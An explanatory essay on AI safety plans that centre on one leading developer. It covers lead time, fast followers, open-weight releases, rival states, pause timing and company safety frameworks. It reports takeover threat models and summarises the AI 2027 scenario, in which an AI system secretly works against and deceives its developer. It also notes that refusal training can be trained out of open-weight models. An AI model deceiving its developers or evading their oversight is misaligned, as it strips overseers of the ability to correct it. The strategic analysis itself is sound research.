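# Fast followers, open-weight releases and rival states in AI safety plans built around one leading developer

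## How safety plans came to be written around one leading developer

Plans for making advanced AI safe usually focus on one company, the leader. The leader is the developer with the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. The plans set out what it should do as its models become dangerous. They consider everyone else mainly as a limit on the leader's time, because sooner or later somebody less careful will have equally powerful AI.

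Karnofsky's essay *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) illustrates the pattern with a thought experiment that later planners have borrowed from. In it, an AI company called Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Transformative AI here means AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution or larger. Magma has between six months and two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such AI, and it can use that time for extra safety measures.

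Magma first appeared in Cotra's July 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, as a company that races to train the most powerful model it can and takes only the obvious precautions. Cotra argued that this would more likely than not end with AI systems taking over. She did not think companies were bound to be this reckless. She used the assumption as a starting point and left it to Karnofsky, then a colleague, to relax it. In Karnofsky's version, Magma takes the danger seriously and has time to act on it.

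### Why fix the scene

Karnofsky called this kind of exercise a nearcast, which means planning on the assumption that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky (2022) introduced the method in *AI strategy nearcasting* on 25 August, four days before the Magma piece. Many actions that help under one theory of the future do harm under another, so someone who keeps every possibility open can recommend almost nothing. Specifying the company, the training method and the rough date makes it possible to recommend what the company should do. The scenarios in which AI comes soonest also leave the least time for working things out later, which is a reason to start with them. Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look pretty silly in some respects with hindsight, but thought it worth doing anyway.

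The focus on a single company has a similar excuse. Karnofsky adopted it "purely for convenience", reasoning that discussing several labs would have meant repeating largely the same advice for each. That is reasonable when considering how to train a model safely, but less obviously so when considering how much time the company can take, which depends on the other labs.

A year earlier, *How to make the best of the most important century?* (Karnofsky, 2021) had contrasted two ways of looking at the problem. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from haste, and the remedy is coordination. In the "competition" frame, what matters is which country or company gets there first. Karnofsky took both seriously but worried that people would overrate competition, partly because helping the good guys win is much more exciting than helping everybody avoid a sloppy mistake. The essay also mentions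 a hybrid view, in which somebody who cares mostly about caution might still want to hurry now to build a lead big enough to allow slowing down later. Magma is roughly in the position this hybrid aims for, since it already has a lead.

Magma is left with a choice between two dangers. If it deploys its system, it may have unwittingly trained something with goals of its own, which then disempowers humanity. Karnofsky called this action risk. If Magma holds back, others may deploy dangerous systems in the meantime, quite possibly with less care than Magma would. This is inaction risk, which is why a plan for one company has to mention other companies.

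The size of the inaction risk depends on how far behind the other developers are. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. For the leader, this is lead time, the period before someone else can deploy a comparable system. A fast follower is a developer that reaches the leader's earlier level within months, partly by learning from what the leader did. A leader spends its lead when it slows its capability work and uses the lead time for safety work. Karnofsky gave Magma a lead of six to 24 months.

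### Where other actors come in

Karnofsky then asked what Magma should do about deployment, both its own and other people's. This part of the scenario added a second actor, IAIA, a hypothetical International AI Agency whose name was modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's. IAIA could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body. It tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and tries to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. As a nonprofit, it could monitor only companies that agreed to let it in, and its main asset would be governments' trust in its advice. Karnofsky assumed that Magma and IAIA both mean well, act well and see each other that way, and admitted that this was rosy. Karnofsky again kept the scenario simple by using just two actors, without claiming that only two would matter, and thought that readers could mostly infer from them what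 other actors ought to do.

The story then runs through three phases, with other actors present in each.

In phase 1, nobody yet has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned (that is, reliably doing what its developers intend). Magma's main job is to produce one. It also guards its model weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run the system, and seeks deals with competitors, ranging from modest information-sharing agreements to mergers. A competitor that holds equity in Magma has less reason to race against it. Karnofsky thought such deals would become easier once Magma looked likely to win, because in 2022 companies had radically different ideas about which of them would matter. Magma also shares what Karnofsky called public goods, such as evidence about how large the danger is and which safety methods work. It has to share selectively, since some of what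 makes a system safer would also help an incautious developer build a stronger one. IAIA monitors the other projects and tries to get them to behave like Magma.

Phase 2 begins when Magma has an aligned and transformative system while less cautious developers are still on their way to deploying a dangerous one. Magma should then deploy its systems, partly for defense. They can find and patch security holes that a misaligned AI would exploit, and look for signs of such an AI at work. Even ordinary commercial products help a little, because a misaligned system trying to make money would have to compete with them. Magma also keeps improving its models so that the safe systems stay ahead of the unsafe ones. Governments are among the customers, and Magma and IAIA might reserve some products for those that let IAIA inspect and, if necessary, stop AI projects on their territory.

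Karnofsky gave several reasons why this might fail. Alignment methods that work on one generation of systems may stop working on the next. Attack may be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems do catastrophic damage in a world full of safe ones. Or incautious developers may spend more and pull ahead.

The "drastic measures" are meant for those cases, and are available in phase 1 as well. IAIA could recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI development by any means necessary, including cyberattack and the credible threat of military force. As a last resort, Magma and IAIA might favour deploying a system that carries a real risk of catastrophe, if the alternative is to let others deploy something worse. Karnofsky wanted a high bar for this, since anyone in Magma's position will be biased toward thinking the world is better off if they go first.

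By phase 3, the danger from misaligned AI is low everywhere. The remaining danger comes from people, since several governments or coalitions may be making credible attempts at permanent dominance. Karnofsky imagined Magma supporting a beneficial coalition, and IAIA perhaps brokering a compromise over who governs what.

A shorter version for general readers, *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022), followed in December. Karnofsky replaced Magma with two groups, cautious and incautious actors, and hoped that the cautious ones, taken together, would at any given time be strong enough to contain the rest. Karnofsky found the prospect nerve-wracking even on the optimistic assumption that a safe system takes only about 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one, because many different players might each decide to skip the extra effort.

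### What the nearcast holds fixed

Karnofsky does take rivals into account. But his nearcast assumes that Magma starts with a lead of six to 24 months, and nothing Magma does afterwards changes that figure.

Karnofsky clearly saw how Magma's lead might change. In the deployment analysis, he warns that exciting new capabilities can create hype and draw incautious developers into the field. He also warns that governments told of the danger clumsily may decide to deploy the most advanced systems possible before their rivals do. He has Magma working to stay ahead, too, so that the whole story could last longer than two years. But he offers these points only as advice and never uses them to adjust the number of months in the lead.

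A developer's lead can be fixed or responsive. A fixed lead stays the same length whatever the leader does, while a responsive lead grows or shrinks because others react to what the leader does. Suppose (with invented numbers) that Magma could deploy in January and its nearest rival the following January. If the lead is fixed at twelve months, Magma can spend nine of them on safety work, deploy in October and still be three months ahead. Now suppose that Magma publishes a frightening demonstration in February as a warning. The rival's investors might see mainly that the technology works and double the budget. If the rival is then ready in September, Magma's October deployment comes a month too late. Alternatively, the demonstration might frighten the rival into adding three months of testing, which would delay it to April and leave Magma six months ahead. Whether publishing was wise depends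 entirely on how others react, and a plan that assumes a fixed lead leaves that reaction out.

Karnofsky's nearcast leaves open whether Magma's lead would respond to Magma's own actions, because it gives two possible reasons why Magma can wait. Magma may have big advantages in money, algorithms or talent, or its closest competitors may be about as cautious as it is. An advantage in talent probably survives a few months of slower work, at least if the talent stays. But competitors can reconsider their caution every quarter, based partly on what Magma is doing, so a lead that depends on their caution responds to Magma's actions almost by definition.

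The leading developer's response also depends on who is following. Trailing companies, publishers of open-weight models and states differ in what they want, how fast they can move and whether anyone can bargain with them.

A trailing company wants roughly what Magma wants, which is customers, staff and investment, and it can react to a rival's release within months. It is also the easiest to bargain with, because its management can sign a contract and its shareholders might accept a stake in the leader, although antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. Most of Karnofsky's phase 1 fits this case well.

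Open-weight models fit these plans much less well, because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters, and nobody can recall them. Before a release, the leader can still talk to the publisher, though the publisher may have its own reasons for releasing, such as winning developers over from the leader's paid products. After the release, the leader would have to bargain with everyone who has a copy. An agency in the style of IAIA, which watches a limited number of large projects, would not be watching those people. Safety training may not survive either. Karnofsky mentioned a conversation with an AI researcher that suggested it could be relatively easy to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and also relatively easy for others to train the refusals back out. With open weights, anyone with some hardware could try to do so. The release also ends the leader's lead time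 over a great many people at once.

A government may care about AI for military reasons that no commercial deal addresses. It may be slow to notice the technology but then move very fast, since it can direct money and chips to a national champion or steal a rival's model. In the fictional scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, China's leading company is more than six months behind when the government learns from its spies what an American model can do, and government hackers steal the weights. The company then prepares to release the stolen model as its own. In that story, the gap closes because of the American developer's own progress. A government that believes a rival's AI would bring a decisive military advantage also has options that companies lack, including sabotage and war.

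Whether anyone can bargain with a state in this position depends largely on what the state takes its interests to be. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author dispute the common view that powerful nations serve their own interests by racing to build highly capable AI before their competitors. They argue that this view underestimates the risks, overestimates the benefits to the winner and neglects the alternatives to racing. If they are right, there is something to negotiate about, but a government also has to believe it, and a leading company has little influence over that.

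### Early doubts about the scenario

Later in 2022, two researchers extended the Magma scenario in a joint essay, with comments from Karnofsky. Both accepted the nearcast's premises, including that Magma has at least a six-month lead and is fairly careful. On those premises, one gave Magma a 25 percent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the other gave it 56 percent. They thought a few months of full-time thought might move their estimates to anywhere from 10 to 50 percent and from 42 to 78 percent, respectively. The more pessimistic researcher added that the estimate might be significantly lower without those premises.

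They also doubted that the leader would necessarily hold the safest system, because alignment is partly luck. Suppose a careful firm has a 10 percent chance of producing an aligned AI and its rival has a 4 percent chance. When the careful firm tests its system, more than half the time the results will lower its own estimate below 4 percent, and it should then prefer to let the rival go first. The two researchers illustrated this with a small model. Each firm's degree of alignment is drawn at random from a range extending 0.5 either side of its safety effort, which is 1 for the careful firm and 0.75 for the other. The value of the outcome rises with the square of the alignment, and testing halves the careful firm's uncertainty. About 30 percent of the time, the careful firm would prefer after testing that the other firm's system be deployed. The numbers are arbitrary, but the lesson doesn't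 depend much on them. Companies might do well to agree in advance to deploy whichever system turns out most aligned. Such an agreement involves several developers, so it is easy to miss in a plan written from Magma's point of view.

The strongest objection is in their list of open questions. They asked how Magma's strategy should change if the assumptions varied, for example if Magma were a government, and then suggested that a lead of six to 24 months might be unlikely. In their view, either the labs can cooperate and have more than two years, or they want to compete and will resort to industrial espionage, leaving the leader less than six months. This is only a guess, offered without evidence. But if it is right, Magma's lead depends on how Magma and the other labs treat each other.

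Later plans mostly kept the same assumptions about the setting, and some made them more rigid. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, by Josh Clymer, reuses the name Magma for a responsible developer and does not directly apply to governments. *What's the short timeline plan?*, by a member of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, finds Karnofsky's list of measures insufficient for the stakes and asks what to tell a company that would accept a delay of at most three months. It assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing and that there will be one or a few projects, almost certainly American, under the protection of the US government. This is a sensible conservative assumption, because a plan that works without any help from politics is worth having, but it also means that nothing in the plan can make the politics better or worse.

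Karnofsky joined Anthropic, a leading developer, full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) allowed that a few developers might conceivably slow down somewhat if they were far ahead of everyone else, but thought it a mistake to get responsible developers to slow down when others won't.

People who accept that a leader's actions may change its lead still disagree about the value of caution, slowdown or disclosure by the leader, and they hold four main views. Some think a careful leader should stay ahead and use its lead to do safety work before it deploys anything more dangerous. Others think restraint only gives the lead to someone worse. Anthropic argued something close to this in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts its warning that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down and they did not. A third group wants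 to bind rivals before anyone slows down much, through a verified slowdown, meaning an agreement to limit the pace of AI development that each party can check the others are keeping. A fourth group expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever the leader does, and wants the leader to use its head start to strengthen the world's defences.

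## The view that a leader should stay ahead and spend its lead on safety

Supporters of this view think a careful company should get to the front, stay there while AI is still fairly harmless, and slow down for safety work just before AI becomes too capable to control. They think this is the best option for a company whose competitors won't stop, though they don't generally think it is safe.

The main argument is that a company that expects the competition to continue should save its slowdown for the late stages of AI development, when a delay would do more for safety. If AI systems soon do most of the research at AI companies, they can do safety research as well, and a month of their work could achieve as much as many months of work by today's researchers. The company with the strongest systems gets this help first. It can also study dangerous behaviour in the systems that show it, while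 a company a year behind has to guess from weaker ones. A month's delay now adds only a month of mostly human work, on models that may have little in common with the dangerous ones, and it uses up lead time that would have been far more useful later.

A leading company also earns revenue that can pay for safety research, and other companies can copy its security and governance practices once it has shown that they work. Governments may also take its warnings more seriously. Josh Clymer points out in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* that when a trailing company asks for a slowdown, officials may suspect that it just wants time to catch up.

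### Scaling first and slowing later

Clymer's Magma is within a few months of the frontier as of early 2025, but isn't necessarily the leader. Its sole aim is to reduce the risk that AI systems, or people using them, take over from democratic governments. It will do dangerous things if they serve that aim. Clymer assumes that AI could automate AI research within three years, and that vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year through better software alone.

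The plan changes when AI makes Magma's software research about three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems, a threshold Clymer admits is fairly arbitrary. Until then, Magma improves its models at close to its maximum speed, and safety work shouldn't slow it by more than about 5 percent.

Clymer concedes that this sounds reckless, and defends it mainly by arguing that speed does little harm at first. Before the threefold point, AI systems probably aren't capable enough to cause an extreme catastrophe. Slowing down also wouldn't get anyone else to slow down, judging by the politics of early 2025. Faster progress, however, gives Magma more AI labour, investment, computing power and influence, and more convincing demonstrations of the danger.

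After the threefold point, each gain in capability carries more risk, and competition becomes more dangerous. Speed also brings smaller benefits, because an even stronger model doesn't make a demonstration much more convincing or deliver many more chips in the few months that matter. Nor can the company make much use of research by AI systems it doesn't trust. Clymer concludes that a major slowdown will probably be worthwhile at some point after this, but finds it hard to say when.

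During the fast phase, most of Magma's safety effort goes into preparation. Clymer's priorities are to warn people about the risks, work out how to get reliable safety research from AI systems, and prepare security strong enough to resist states. If AI help makes research ten times as fast for eight months, it produces more than six years of ordinary progress in that time. A company that hasn't learned to check AI-produced research would waste much of that progress. Some security measures, such as protections built into chips, take too long to develop to be left until the last minute.

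Clymer then considers three options for Magma. It could automate its research safely, which means reaching a handoff, when a developer lets AI systems run further AI research and safety work. It could join other frontier developers in a pause of more than about four months. Or it could withdraw from the race, slowing down alone and letting others overtake it.

Clymer would always choose the coordinated pause if it looked plausible. Otherwise, the choice depends mainly on Magma's position in the race. If Magma is among the leaders, it should aim for safe automation, since it can withdraw later if it has to. If it is about to fall decisively behind, it should withdraw and put its resources into safety while it still has some influence. Clymer holds these two rules only weakly. The argument for staying in the race assumes that Magma would be willing to withdraw later, when it would be giving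 up much more.

### How much lead there is to spend

Clymer doesn't quantify the lead. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes a series of scenarios, each with less political will and less lead time than the one before.

Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides about ten years, enough for extensive safety work and a slow, controlled transition to very capable AI. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for a concentrated safety effort. In Plan C, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. It spends that time on alignment and tries to reach a handoff quickly, even if the result is "janky".

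In Plan D, the company has almost no lead time to spend on safety, because its leadership has little interest in using the lead that way. A small team does what safety research it can with a limited share of the company's computing power and tries to prepare a handoff that might plausibly be safe. Plan E is for a company where hardly anyone is trying to reduce the risks, and its priority is to create some political will.

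Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. These are personal judgements. Extra time probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a world that can agree on Plan A is likely to be more careful in other ways too.

The view that a leader should spend its lead on safety is essentially a case for Plan C, which Greenblatt doesn't consider ideal. The argument for working on Plan C is that the safer plans require cooperation that may never happen. Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leadership of AI companies matter a great deal.

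### When to pause, and how much to keep back

In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, published a roadmap for this situation, co-written by Greenblatt. It accompanies *AI 2040*, whose main scenario involves a treaty between the United States and China, but the roadmap is for a company with far less time. The company leads by one to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of takeover, although it is still biased towards pressing on. The co-authors think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the roadmap.

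Like Clymer, they treat a roughly threefold research speed-up as the end of the preparation phase. But the company then keeps improving its AI systems, under closer watch, and uses them for safety research. It pauses only when the systems are capable enough to take over AI research and ongoing safety research if the company could trust them. During the pause, the company stops making them more generally capable and tries to make them trustworthy and better at safety work. It then hands the research over to them.

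The case for waiting this long is that a later pause gives the company more help from AI and lets it study systems closer to the ones it will have to trust. Waiting only makes sense if the earlier stages are relatively safe. If the company could lose control of weaker systems, waiting adds risk, and under the roadmap the company accepts some of that risk in exchange for more time at the end.

The co-authors also argue against waiting even longer, because they expect human understanding to be the bottleneck by this point. People have to check the AI systems' research before relying on it, so smarter systems would mostly produce more unchecked work.

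There are exceptions. A company with an unusually long lead can pause earlier and still have time left at the critical stage. An early slowdown may also shrink the lead only slightly if rivals advance mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, since the rivals would slow down too.

Magma shouldn't use up its whole lead before handing control to AI systems, because the competition continues after the handoff. Those systems will have to build successors and make sure the successors are trustworthy too. If a reckless rival has already caught up, the systems will face Magma's original problem with no time left, and will have to either cut corners or fall behind.

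The roadmap sketches several ways out of this. The AI systems might share an alignment method with everyone, outrun all competitors, help bring in regulation that binds them, or stop them by sabotage. All of these probably take time. Sharing a method also works only if the method doesn't slow development much, because developers who are racing hard won't adopt it otherwise. A method that slows development a lot would slow the leader too, so the leader would need a larger reserve. When alignment is difficult, the company will also want a longer pause, and the pause and the reserve have to fit in the same few months. The roadmap treats this as a trade-off to revisit as evidence comes in, with a longer pause if there are signs that the AI systems are scheming and a shorter one if there are signs that competitors are close.

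The leader can also try to lengthen its lead. The roadmap suggests using AI labour to show governments the dangers and to develop technology for checking compliance with international agreements. If this worked, the company would move from Plan C towards Plan B or even Plan A.

### What the months buy

A company that has a six-month lead and reserves two months for after the handoff can pause for four months. If AI help makes safety research ten times as fast, the company can do 40 months of safety research at the normal pace during that pause. In general, with a lead of *L* months, a reserve of *R* months and a speed-up of *s*, the pause yields *s* × (*L* − *R*) months of work.

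| Lead | Reserve | Pause | Research speed-up | Ordinary work gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | 10 times | 40 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | 1 month | 10 times | 10 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | 3 times | 12 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | 1 month | 3 times | 3 months |

Halving the lead cuts the safety work by three quarters, because the two-month reserve is subtracted from the lead first. Reducing the speed-up from tenfold to threefold is a larger percentage cut, but it reduces the work by slightly less. If the lead is two months or less, the company has no time to pause, however fast its AI systems work.

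The threefold row also shows why supporters want to pause late. If the company paused as soon as its research was three times as fast, its four-month lead would give it at most 12 months' worth of work. If it waited for a tenfold speed-up and still had a four-month lead, it would get 40 months' worth.

Tenfold is probably too high, though. In one of the roadmap's rough estimates, the speed-up in safety research equals the speed-up in AI research raised to the power of 0.6. If AI research went ten times as fast, safety research would go only about four times as fast. For safety research to go ten times as fast, AI research would have to go about 46 times as fast.

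One of the roadmap's co-authors was 80 percent confident that AI research would be five to 100 times as fast by the time of the pause. By the same formula, safety research would be about 2.6 to 16 times as fast, and a four-month pause would yield roughly 11 to 63 months of work. But the result depends most on how much of the lead is left after the reserve. With a tenfold speed-up and a two-month reserve, the roadmap's range of one to 12 months for the lead would yield between zero and 100 months of extra work.

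The lead may also shrink as AI speeds up the follower's research. Clymer guesses that a threefold speed-up in software research would make overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. At that pace, a follower could make six months of progress in four. If the leader kept two months in reserve, its pause would shrink from four months to two, and at a tenfold speed-up the pause would yield 20 months of safety work instead of 40. AI would speed up the leader's research too, but that wouldn't preserve its lead during a pause.

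### Two endings from the same two-month lead

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that has to choose whether to spend a short lead on safety. OpenBrain has an AI system, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company and asks to stop using it. But the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind, helped by an earlier model that China stole from OpenBrain. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

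In one ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. DeepCent falls another month behind, to three months, and China's leader, frightened of both American power and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leadership asks the US President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The race continues, and the AI eventually kills everyone. By the logic of spending a lead, the extra month should have made it easier to slow down, but the people in charge took it as a reason to carry on.

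In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, confirms that Agent-4 has been deceiving it and shuts the system down. The replacement, Safer-1, is much easier to monitor but speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain has lost its lead by December.

OpenBrain regains its lead with government help. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the top five trailing American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, while China has about 10 percent. By February 2028, OpenBrain's newest system speeds up research 200-fold, and DeepCent's speeds it up 150-fold.

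So the leader spends more than its whole lead, and recovers because the government can give it a new one. Magma couldn't count on that kind of help. The takeover of the other companies' computing power also frightens China, which wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same problem, but it doesn't dare slow down. It picks an alignment method that is quick and takes few resources, and ends up with a misaligned AI.

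The committee has the same evidence and the same two-month lead in both endings, and only two members would need to change their votes to change the outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't recommend the rest of that ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but the scenario is still fiction and can't be used to estimate how likely real officials are to vote either way.

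The lead could be even shorter. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a variant of the same story, puts two American competitors one month behind OpenBrain, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Each company believes that if it slows down, it will lose to the others. A one-month lead leaves no time for a pause if two months must be kept in reserve. The government eventually orders Agent-4 shut down, and the United States falls behind China, which has secretly obtained a copy.

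### Doubts about the lead

To decide how long to pause, the leader needs to know how far ahead it is, and it may not know. It can test the models its rivals release but not the ones they keep to themselves. *AI 2027* lists as a takeaway that the public is months behind what AI companies have internally, and a company without spies is in much the same position with its rivals. Benchmark scores are also hard to convert into months. Euronews (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 39 points, or 2.7 percent, ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. That gap suggests a close race among released models, but a company couldn't tell from it how long it could safely pause.

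Overestimating the lead could have serious consequences. If the leader thinks it is six months ahead and pauses for four, a rival that is really three months behind will catch up a month before the pause ends. Theft makes this worse because it can erase a lead overnight without the leader noticing.

Supporters say the company should invest early in security, watch its competitors and shorten the pause if they turn out to be closer than expected. The months it has held in reserve also give it some margin for error, though using them this way leaves fewer for after the handoff. These precautions are sensible, but they don't help much against a rival that keeps its best model secret until the pause is nearly over.

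Another objection is that staying ahead provokes others to go faster, much as Karnofsky warned that hype could. Clymer lists this pressure on competitors as a downside. The leader could respond by releasing nothing more advanced than what others already offer. But Clymer's Magma relies on releases for the revenue and investment that keep it near the front, so holding back would probably shrink its lead.

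Clymer replies that the added pressure does little harm early on, when the systems are still weak, and that competitors wouldn't slow down anyway. Magma could also offer to share the benefits of AI in return for restraint. But the claim about competitors was a judgement about the politics of early 2025 and may be out of date. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field. If they mean it, a slowdown by the leader might get others to slow down sooner than Clymer assumed, and racing to the threefold point would waste that opportunity.

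The hardest objection to answer is that the company may never slow down. Until AI is catastrophically dangerous, the company's leaders can always say they need to raise money and keep up now so that they can do good later. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is sincere, because until then a company that intends to slow down will behave much like one that doesn't. Clymer's plan is explicitly not meant to be enforceable. The people who decide may also have a lot to lose. *AI 2027* points out that OpenBrain's leadership and the senior defence officials would give up a great deal of power by slowing down.

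The roadmap raises largely the same worry. It predicts that real companies will act much less reasonably than it recommends and will race past the point where they should pause. It also predicts that the handoff will happen by default, as people become too slow to follow what their AI systems are doing, though deciding on it deliberately would be safer.

Clymer's answer is that companies should agree in advance on what would trigger a slowdown and keep lines of communication open so that they can act on it. Greenblatt's emphasis on company staff and leadership suggests also having people inside the company who will insist on the pause when the time comes. Supporters could also argue that a company unwilling to slow down at the most dangerous moment probably wouldn't have slowed down earlier either. That is a fair reply to people who want the company to pause alone today, but it is less convincing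 to those who want somebody outside the company to hold it to its promise. By July 2026, many people in the industry wanted such outside enforcement. Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would apply to all of them at the same time, with some way to verify that a slowdown was really happening.

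## The view that restraint only hands the lead to others

Some people want rules that bind every company at once because they fear that slowing down alone would backfire. If a careful company slows, its competitors may carry on, and a less careful one may reach dangerous AI first. That could be riskier for the world than if the careful company had kept going. People who accept this replacement argument think one company's slowdown mostly changes who is in front. They can still believe that AI is dangerous and that safety work is useful.

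Two leading developers have made versions of the argument. Anthropic did so in February 2026 when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. OpenAI made a related point in November, when chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, in OpenAI's view, cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI also wrote that pausing its most capable models in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

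OpenAI used the worry that restraint only hands the lead to others to argue for rules that would cover everyone, but someone who doubts such rules are coming can use it to argue for continuing development.

This argument holds only if a competitor is close enough to take the lead, is more dangerous than the company it would overtake, and wouldn't become much more careful in response to the leader's example.

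### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that a leader and a rival are both trying to build transformative AI, and that only the first system to arrive matters. If the leader rushes, it has an 80 percent chance of arriving first, and its system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the leader is careful, those chances fall to 50 percent and 4 percent. The rival's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

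If *p* is the leader's chance of arriving first, *a* the risk from the leader's system and *b* the risk from the rival's, the total risk is *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*. If the leader rushes, the total is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20, or 12 percent. If the leader is careful, it is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20, also 12 percent. Caution lowers the leader's contribution to the total by six percentage points and raises the rival's by the same amount.

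That calculation assumes that the rival behaves the same way whatever the leader does. The result changes if the rival reacts:

| Leader's choice | Rival's risk if first | Leader's share of the risk | Rival's share of the risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 20% | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Careful, rival doesn't react | 20% | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Careful, rival takes more care | 15% | 2% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
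| Careful, rival takes less care | 25% | 2% | 12.5% | 14.5% |

The first two rows are deliberately equal so that only the rival's reaction determines whether caution helps. Either reaction is plausible. A rival under less pressure has more time for testing, and customers or regulators may start to expect from it what they got from the leader. But a rival that suddenly has a good chance of coming first may drop some of its own precautions to take that chance. Researchers use formal race models to work out when each of these happens.

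The length of the lead matters too. If the careful leader still had an 80 percent chance of arriving first, the total would be 7.2 percent. With a 60 percent chance it would be 10.4 percent, and with a 40 percent chance 13.6 percent, which is worse than rushing. People who want a leader to use its lead for safety can therefore accept the replacement argument in principle, because they think the leader can slow down for a while and still come first.

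It also matters how dangerous the rival is, even if it never reacts. If the rival's risk is always 15 percent, the overall risk is 11 percent with rushing and 9.5 percent with caution. If the rival's risk is always 25 percent, the overall risk is 13 percent with rushing and 14.5 percent with caution. So a company will see more reason to rush if it thinks its competitors are more dangerous.

The example assumes that the danger ends once somebody arrives first, which favours rushing. A real rival might well deploy its own system a few months later. If a rival in second place still poses half its original risk, or 10 percent, and everything else is unchanged, the total risk is about 19 percent with rushing and about 17 percent with caution. Coming first is a large advantage only if the leader can use its head start to contain the systems that follow, as Magma tries to do in the second phase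 of Karnofsky's nearcast.

### How company policies treat competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a narrower version of the argument. It covers AI systems that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. A system that reaches the High threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. One that reaches the more serious Critical threshold also needs them during development.

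The framework also has a marginal-risk clause, which lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done. It must also conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and share information that backs this up.

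OpenAI's clause is much more modest than the general argument that restraint only hands the lead to others. A company that races because a rival might overtake it is acting on a prediction, whereas OpenAI can use the clause only after a rival has built something dangerous. OpenAI would also have trouble confirming anything about a system that the rival keeps private.

The reasoning behind the clause is most convincing for misuse. If anybody can already get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's unguarded model, OpenAI won't prevent many attacks by making an equally capable model refuse. The reasoning is much less convincing for AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes, because one company's unsafe system doesn't make another's safer. If two systems each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.75 percent, nearly twice the risk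 from one. The clause covers both kinds of danger, but the condition about overall risk should rule out most uses of it for the second kind.

The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor prevents two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, since they can't both be the more protective one. But both could still settle for safeguards slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer. Only the condition about overall risk prevents that, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

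Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, considers whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it takes into account the risk that other companies' models already create. The marginal-risk clause's special conditions don't apply to these decisions, although OpenAI separately promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

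OpenAI decides whether a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons by comparing the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's later release doesn't make an OpenAI model count as less dangerous. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly uses a world without generative AI as its baseline for weapons of mass destruction. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes the DeepMind passage. It also quotes Meta's policy, under which the thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Taken literally, a model doesn't uniquely enable something that a competitor's model already makes possible, so a careless competitor might lower the danger rating of Meta's own models.

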